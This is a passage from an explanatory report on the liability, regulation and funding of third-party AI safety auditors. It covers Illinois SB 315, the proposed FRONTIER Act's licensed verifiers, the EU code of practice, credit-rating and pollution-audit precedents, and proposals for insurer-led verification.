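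Causation is harder for the patient to prove. The patient has to show that the hospital would have rejected an assistant with a harm rate of 5 in 100,000, and that the bad advice caused the injury. If the hospital's managers testified that they would have accepted the higher rate because their nurses' telephone line also makes mistakes, the claim against the auditor would fail. The patient would usually have better claims against the maker and the hospital, so the auditor would be the main target only if the other two could not pay or had good defences.

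### Liability caps in engagement letters

Auditors can limit their losses through the engagement letter, the contract in which the client hires them. Outside financial audits, these letters commonly cap the auditor's liability at the fee or a small multiple of it.

For financial audits, the law often restricts contract terms that limit the auditor's liability. In the UK, shareholders must approve any cap, each cap covers one year's accounts, and courts enforce it only as far as it is fair and reasonable. German law fixes the limit at €16 million for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company. In the United States, the SEC does not consider auditors independent if their client has agreed to cover losses from the auditors' own negligence. A voluntary AI audit generally falls outside these rules, so the parties have much more freedom to set a cap, though they cannot exclude liability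 for fraud.

A low cap on damages weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Suppose that having physicians check the grader would cost the firm $150,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million loss to the maker by ten percentage points. Without a cap, the check would save the firm an expected $1 million in damages. With a cap equal to the firm's $400,000 fee, the check would save only $40,000, so a firm that considered only damages would skip it.

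A liability cap does not bind a hospital that never signed the contract, so auditors use other wording to limit claims by outsiders. They may state who is entitled to use the report, or require readers to waive their claims before receiving a copy. UK auditors commonly write that they accept responsibility only to the company's shareholders as a body. A similar sentence in an AI audit could defeat the hospital's claim under section 552, because it is evidence of whom the auditor meant to influence.

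### Losing the right to practise

Auditors can face criminal charges as well as damages. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were flawed, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

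Most of those people had nothing to do with Enron. The collapse also left only four firms able to audit most multinationals, so prosecutors have reason to hesitate before bringing charges that could destroy another. AI auditing has even fewer established organisations, and a government that depended on two or three of them would face the same problem.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives certify their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that could impose smaller penalties. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit public companies and can fine them, suspend them or revoke their registration. Securities Lawyer 101's *Accell Audit & Compliance, P.A. Permanently Revoked by the PCAOB* describes the PCAOB's case against a Florida firm that was the principal auditor for 28 public companies a year.

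State boards can also act against an accountant's licence. Findings by the PCAOB or the SEC may give them grounds to do so, according to *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*, published by NASBA, the boards' national association. The Maryland Board of Public Accountancy lists one accountant who lost a licence after SEC discipline, and another who received a 60-day suspension and a $25,000 penalty for breaching auditing standards. Professional bodies can impose lighter penalties. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes a settlement in which an accountant accused of planning a benefits plan audit poorly and gathering too little evidence was admonished and had to complete 21.5 hours of training.

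An AI evaluator who is not an accountant has no such licence to lose. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation.

### The 2026 allegations about SOC reports

A licensed auditor who gives a wrong opinion may not be punished quickly. In March 2026 *Delve*, by the anonymous writer deepdelver, accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance for its customers. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. The writer alleged that Delve had invented evidence of board meetings and tests, drafted the auditors' conclusions, and sent customers to firms that approved the results without real checks.

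Delve denied the allegations and said independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). IANS warned that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them might face the legal consequences.

The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It said it would take action against members who had breached professional standards or skipped peer review. It can refer unlicensed firms to state boards but cannot discipline them itself.

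The response was mostly closer supervision. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning the accountants who carry out peer reviews that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm works suspiciously fast, reviewers may now compare about five of its engagements, led by different partners, to see whether the risk assessments, samples and tests are identical. From 1 June the AICPA also planned to contact review teams before they inspected firms with SOC 2 clients. A firm that fails its review may have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider review its work.

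Delve parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Infinity Compliance. No penalty against an auditor in the case was publicly known by early December.

Comparing files is a good way to catch copied reports, but it might not catch the faulty grader, because an AI auditor could write a different report for every client and use the same bad grader each time. To notice the fault, the reviewer would need to know how to test a grader, which few accountants have had reason to learn.

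### Should AI auditors have a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some or all liability if that party meets stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not leave a liability gap.

The argument for protecting the testing itself is strong. An auditor may have to attack a model, get past its filters or ask it for dangerous instructions. A developer could treat this as a breach of its terms and close the auditor's account or sue. Stopping the developer from doing so does not leave the hospital or its patients worse off.

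Protecting auditors from claims over their opinions is more contentious. Negligence law already excuses an auditor who was careful, but the auditor may have to prove it in a long trial. Langenbucher argues that vague AI laws make lawsuits costly and insurance expensive, and that the fear of liability can push auditors towards excessive monitoring. Langenbucher therefore argues against strict liability and prefers to control quality through accreditation and independence rules. Fear of liability could also lead a small non-profit to disclaim all responsibility or stop issuing opinions.

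However, suppose a patient suffers a $3 million injury, the developer goes bankrupt, and the hospital reasonably relied on the audit. If a safe harbour protects the auditor, the patient may have nobody to sue. If the law also gave developers some protection for passing an audit, even a solvent developer might not have to pay.

The best-practices condition does not yet solve this, because AI auditing has few established best practices. If lawmakers wrote today's methods into a safe harbour, an auditor could keep using an approved grader after researchers had shown that it missed most harmful answers. Auditors would have a legal reason not to switch to a better grader until somebody updated the approved methods.

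Lawmakers could instead limit what a careless auditor pays. Section 11 does this with a ceiling on damages. Since 1995, US law has also generally required defendants in securities-fraud cases to pay only their own share of the loss, unless they knowingly broke the law. Under a similar rule for AI audits, an auditor who was 20 percent responsible for the patient's $3 million injury would owe $600,000. That is more than its fee, but the prospect of one such claim would not justify the $150,000 physician check. If the check again cut the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, it would save the firm an expected $60,000. If the maker were bankrupt and the hospital had not been careless, the patient would still be $2.4 million short.

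## What do the new AI laws require of auditors?

Most AI developers can still choose whether to hire an outside auditor. Illinois is the first US state to require the largest developers to hire one. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent annual audits from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

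The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would add independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to check AI developers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are asked to use outside evaluators.

| Scheme | Who needs an outsider | What the outsider judges | Who may do the work | What a careless outsider risks under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
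| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on its safety framework and disclosures | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), compliance audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Same as Illinois | Nothing |
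| FRONTIER Act (July text), IVO assessment | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Holders of a federal licence | Loss of the licence |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | How the model performs in tests for severe risks | Evaluators with relevant expertise, testing experience and information security | Nothing |

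### Who may audit in Illinois

The first Illinois threshold is based on computing power, so a very capable model can fall below it if its developer trained it efficiently. The maker of the medical assistant would probably not need an audit, but the developer of the underlying model might.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a competent auditor to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve them in advance.

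Even these requirements came late. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, told auditors to follow best practices but did not require them to be competent or independent. Two days later, Senate Republican leader John Curran told a committee that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, added both requirements.

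An auditor counts as independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and the developer does not make the fee depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law does not expressly stop an audit firm from selling consulting services to the same developer or auditing it for twenty years in a row, but the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the audit team.

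The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or hands-on testing of a model. An auditor could argue that nobody can assess a company's internal controls without talking to the people who operate them, but a developer could reply that the clause covers only "materials". The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by also listing personnel and systems.

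### What the Illinois auditor signs

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The text is narrower, because it limits the audit to one section of the Act and leaves out the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers. In the audited section, a large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
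- publish a report on each new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor did the work. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The law sets no assurance level, so the work behind that signature could range from two weeks of reading to six months of testing.

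Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add a filter to any that scores above 60 percent. The auditor finds that the developer kept this promise, testing all six of the year's models and adding the filter to the only one that scored above 60. The auditor does not have to decide whether 60 is a safe threshold or whether a model that scored 55 is dangerous, so readers would learn little from the auditor's signature about how the models behave.

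The ban on false statements could lead the auditor to investigate further. To judge whether the developer complied, a thorough auditor would compare the published results with the internal test records, which would probably expose a developer that had run ten tests for dangerous abilities and published only the one clean result. A less thorough auditor might just ask a manager whether the published statements were true. The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed what those are for AI safety.

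### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must generally describe and justify them.

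The regulators can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions for them as for the public. The 11 May draft would have let the developer withhold passages from regulators only as far as federal law required, but the 19 May amendment dropped that limit.

The developer may therefore be the only party with a complete copy, because it can stop the auditor from keeping one. It must keep that copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The attorney general could probably get the full text during a lawsuit but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for them might be in the redacted passages.

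### Penalties for developers but not for auditors

A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework risks civil penalties under the Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit report that lists departures from the framework therefore gives the state evidence against the company that paid for it. Developers cannot withhold a bad result, as some New York employers did with their bias audits, but they have a reason to hire auditors with a lenient interpretation of "substantially".

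The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly certifies that a developer complied, so the state cannot use it to fine the audit firm or bar it from the next year's audit. The drafts of 11 and 19 May had no such penalty either.

The 11 May draft of the bill let only the attorney general seek the civil penalties, but did not address whether anyone else could sue over a violation. The 19 May amendment added that nothing in the Act creates a private right of action, so private parties cannot base a lawsuit on the Act alone. According to Schweikert, the amendments clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

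Auditors can still be sued, because another clause preserves everyone's rights and remedies under existing law. A hospital could sue a careless auditor for negligent misrepresentation, but it would probably lose if the audit was meant only for the state and the general public.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details of the July text may no longer hold. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July text would have prevented states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI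 bills yet* (December 2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. For the very largest developers, it adds a licensed IVO. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the IVO assesses whether a framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it properly. The Illinois auditor can ignore that question. In the bioweapons example, the auditor would check that the developer added the filter, and the IVO would judge whether 60 percent was a safe threshold.

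To get a licence, an IVO would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. The government could read the unredacted version on request. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. This would help with models that change after an audit, for which yearly opinions work badly.

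The IVO would have to judge whether mitigation is adequate, which the July text defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic as directly as physicians can count harmful answers in a sample of conversations. Two competent IVOs' estimates of that chance could differ tenfold, and the IVOs could also disagree about the value of faster drug research, so a signed opinion would be partly a value judgement.

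The July text also bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations. The main penalty for an IVO is losing its licence, as the text's fines apply only to developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

That penalty is harsher than negligence law in one respect. A careful auditor who turns out to be wrong owes no damages, but an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The government could check for such failures before a disaster by ordering a fresh assessment to see whether another team reached the same result. If only two or three IVOs existed,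 though, officials might hesitate to shut one down.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Licensing can keep capable newcomers out of a field that already has too few evaluators, but without it the government would have no licence to revoke when an evaluator did poor work. Connecticut has chosen to try IVOs in a pilot programme, which could show whether they find real faults before anyone makes them compulsory.

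### Immunity for the verifier

The July text would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that shields the makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the claimant must show that the IVO intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the good.

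An IVO that used a faulty automated grader without checking it against experts would be careless but would not come close to meeting that definition. The exception covers only death and injury, so a company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied in its report.

The best argument for the immunity is that victims would lose less from it than it seems, because no verifier could pay for a catastrophe anyway. The bill covers disasters on the same scale as California's SB 53, with damage that can exceed $1 billion. A firm with $20 million in assets would go bankrupt long before victims recovered their losses, and fear of such a claim could keep good evaluators out of the market.

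It would still remove a reason to be careful that a cap on liability would partly preserve. Under the July text, the incentive to be careful comes almost entirely from the licence, so it depends on how closely the Commerce Department watches.

### Safe harbours for audited developers

Laws can also reward a developer for passing an audit. California's SB 813, which failed, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. An early version would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage.

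If a certificate bars an injured person's claim, the judge dismisses the lawsuit, perhaps before that person has seen any of the developer's records. If it creates a presumption, the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise. If it is only evidence, the jury weighs it with the other evidence.

Whether a certificate is only evidence or bars the claim could decide the case of a patient injured by the medical assistant. Suppose the assistant has a certificate, but the certifier's grader missed nine out of ten harmful answers. If the certificate is only evidence, the patient's lawyers can demand the test records, hire an expert to check the grader and show the jury that the certificate is unreliable. If it bars the claim, the patient may never learn that the grader was faulty.

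US law on medical devices has used both approaches. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a burst catheter could not sue its maker under state law for a defective design, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a much lighter procedure. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 hours on the lighter one. A public agency checked the devices in both cases, but under SB 813 a private body that needed to keep its clients would have done the checking.

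The case for a safe harbour is weaker where audits are compulsory, as they will be in Illinois, because its supporters argue that developers will submit to a voluntary audit only if they get something in return. The Illinois law gives audited developers no protection from lawsuits, though it excuses false statements about risks that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a clean report could help a developer argue that its statement met that test. Similarly, signing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act does not stop an injured person from suing, but developers may use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

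### The White House Accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The Accord does not define a qualified auditor.

It also had no deadlines until December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

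A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that had never tested a language model. The assessors that OpenAI signed in November, such as METR, know far more about models than most accounting firms do, but the Accord's terms do not distinguish between the two kinds of auditor. The Accord carries no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as a deceptive statement to customers.

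The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it is more specific about who may evaluate models. Signatories whose models pose the most severe risks agree to have independent external evaluators test them, in addition to testing them internally. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models, and suitable information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it.

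The code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it means the most unusual risks, which have the fewest experts, may get the least outside testing.

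These evaluators produce test results and do not have to sign an opinion on the developer's claims. Meta, which joined the White House Accord, declined to sign the EU code in 2025.

### Can audits come before standards?

The main industry objection in Illinois was that the state was requiring audits before anyone had agreed how to do them. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. On this view, a developer could be held liable for failing an audit that had no agreed criteria.

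Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that suitable auditors already existed. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he pointed to a growing group of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. This does not address the objection, because it shows that developers will find someone to hire, not that two of those firms would reach the same conclusion about the same developer. Despite the objection, the bill passed with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

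Linero's concern is strongest where the auditor has to judge whether safeguards are adequate. It is weaker for most of the Illinois audit, because the developer's framework sets the standard. Anyone can check whether a company tested all six models as promised. A vague framework is harder to audit against, but the developer who wrote it can clarify it.

A better reply to Linero is that auditors develop standards by doing audits. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, argues that the FRONTIER Act should not require one testing method by law. It wants competing verifiers to improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable.

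Financial auditing developed in a similar way, but only after a scandal. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a US drug company, did not exist. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had followed normal practice, which did not require them to inspect the stock or ask customers to confirm what they owed. The accounting profession made both checks standard in 1939. Accountants had already been auditing companies for decades, and a rulebook written in advance might well have left out both checks.

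AI auditors could learn from one another's smaller failures, such as using a grader that misses most harmful answers, but only if they hear about them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, so officials could respond to one verifier's mistake with a rule for all verifiers. Illinois assigns no agency to write audit standards. Its auditors must describe their methods in their reports, but the developer can redact parts of that description before other auditors see it.

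## Who should pay the auditor, and can an insurer do the job?

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as does the maker of the medical assistant. If the auditor reports that the assistant gives seriously harmful advice five times as often as advertised, the maker can hire a different firm next year.

Even donor-funded evaluators such as METR can face similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, which may tempt them to soften their findings. Changing who pays would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access.

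### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA for the safest down to "junk". Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) reports that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products like these. By April 2010, 93 percent of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime (high-risk) mortgages had fallen to junk.

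Levin's Senate subcommittee found emails in which staff discussed the pressure. An analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities but did not use it to retest securities it had already rated. An AI auditor would do much the same if it switched to a better grader but did not use it to recheck its earlier opinions.

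S&P settled with the federal government and 19 states in 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, the company admitted that its business relationships with issuers influenced when it tested and introduced new rating models.

Besides the conflict of interest, the bad ratings also resulted from the agencies having little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform. AI auditors have a similar lack of data. A change in the 1970s gives cleaner evidence about the effect of fees. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the gap closed. S&P raised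 its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

*The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* interprets the higher ratings differently. It found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, perhaps because issuers gave them more private information. Both effects may be real, so an AI developer may show more to an auditor it has hired, and that auditor may still go easy on the developer.

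### What a lenient opinion is worth

Suppose the medical assistant's auditor expects five more years of work from the maker at $400,000 a year, half of it profit. Keeping the client is then worth $1 million in profit. The auditor could keep the client by being less thorough, for example by never having physicians check its automated grader. If its opinion were discovered to be wrong, the auditor would owe the maker $10 million in damages and lose other clients worth $5 million in profit.

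An audit firm gains from leniency if the profit it protects is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss exposure would cause. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the firm does better to be strict. If its contract caps damages at the $400,000 fee, the expected loss falls to $540,000 and the firm does better to be lenient.

| Situation | Profit kept by leniency | Loss if exposed | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
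|---|---|---|---|
| No cap on damages | $1 million | $15 million | 6.7 percent |
| Damages capped at the fee | $1 million | $5.4 million | 18.5 percent |
| Capped, and no other clients leave | $1 million | $0.4 million | Always pays |

The chance of exposure may well be low, because no single hospital has enough conversations to detect the true rate. A liability cap would not protect a firm that knowingly signed a false opinion, but it is hard to prove that a firm deliberately avoided looking.

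The people who sign may also care less about the firm's future than assumed in the table. A witness told Levin's subcommittee about a banker who answered a question about a deal's terms with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". S&P paid its settlement eight years after issuing the last of the ratings that the settlement covered.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that some auditors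 were skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
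- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, a step the researchers called a backcheck.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported about 37 percent of readings as just below the limit, but backchecks found only about 10 percent there. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust, while standard audits caught only 7 percent.

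The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator often threatened to close plants or cut off their power when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely when they were slightly over it.

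The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. By the study's rough estimate, the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015.

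### Few developers and few auditors

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI audits. The fee has to cover the work, as it did in Gujarat. A firm that offered a basic audit of a frontier developer for $50,000, a small fraction of the likely cost, would probably be skipping part of the work.

Random assignment is less promising. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only six companies signed the White House Accord, and few evaluators can examine their models. Evaluators also specialise, Apollo Research in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong experts. A regulator could draw only from evaluators qualified for each risk, but if there were just two, each would expect to audit the same developer again soon and might not want to offend it.

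Backchecks would suit the medical assistant well, as long as the maker kept the tested version available. A second team could repeat a fifth of the test conversations and have physicians judge the answers. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was at fault. Two teams testing an AI system, however, might get different results because one was better at drawing out bad behaviour. If the claim is that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a second team has no measurement to repeat, so a regulator could not pay the auditor a bonus for accuracy.

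### Weil's case for insurers

Gujarat paid auditors more for accurate reports. An insurer also has a financial incentive to be accurate, because it loses money on claims when it underestimates a risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers verify them.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects that under plans such as the FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), developers will choose lenient IVOs and competition will lower standards. An insurer has a reason to judge a developer's risk accurately, because it pays more in claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO, demand safety fixes as a condition of cover, and reassess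 the risk when a developer starts a major training run. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge any model itself.

Developers would still choose and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer could lose far more than the premium it collects. Suppose the medical assistant holds a million conversations a year, and one in five seriously harmful answers leads to a $1 million payout. The insurer would expect to pay $2 million a year at the advertised rate of 1 seriously harmful answer in 100,000 conversations, but $10 million at the true rate of 5 in 100,000. An insurer charging a $3 million premium would have good reason to spend $150,000 on physicians to check the grader.

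This incentive applies only to harm for which the developer is legally liable. If patients rarely sue, or cannot prove what caused their injuries, the insurer can profit from insuring a dangerous product. The insurer also has no stake in whether the product works as well as the hospital was told, unless the policy covers that loss. An insurer would normally keep its findings private, so Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

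Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers now pay for UL's testing. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. In Weil's account, UL stays reliable today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want real testing. But many victims of a frontier model, such as a company it hacks, would not have been its customers.

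The history supports Weil on how a testing laboratory can earn trust, and UL kept its reputation after the companies it tests started paying it. But fire insurers had an easier job than AI insurers would. Fires were common enough to learn from, and each usually destroyed a limited amount of property. Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include Weil and two people from the AI insurance start-up AIUC, consider insurers natural clients for auditors. They still don't recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

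### Pricing rare and extreme losses

Weil argues from precedent that insurers can provide cover without loss data. They covered satellite launches before there was a record of satellite losses, and from 1957 they covered nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and they can charge more when evidence is limited. Developers could then lower their premiums by giving insurers more information.

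These precedents show that insurers will sell cover early, but not that their first prices are accurate. Insurers would correct a bad price for the medical assistant within a few years, as claims came in. They would learn much less about the risk of a catastrophe from ten years without one, which is 99 percent likely if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000 and still 90 percent likely if it is 1 in 100. Underwriters would therefore have to rely on evaluations, which can be as imprecise as METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

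A second problem is that extreme losses can far exceed what an insurer has to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year. Beyond that limit the insurer is as judgment-proof as a small audit firm. It cannot be made to pay, so the larger losses do not deter it. The nuclear precedent has the same gap, because the 1957 law that set up the insurance also capped the industry's liability.

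Weil accepts that insurance cannot price these risks. For larger losses, he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, or having the government share the cost, as it does for terrorism. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. Weil adds that many precautions, such as better protection against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. But others reduce only ordinary losses. An insurer worried about medical claims could require the assistant to refer every patient with chest pain to a doctor, which would not stop the underlying model from helping someone make a pathogen.

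### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

Supporters of IVOs reply that a verifier that grades too easily risks losing its government licence and its reputation. Weil thinks these threats are real but too weak to outweigh developers' demand for leniency, and also argues that a government with enough expertise to police IVOs would hardly need them.

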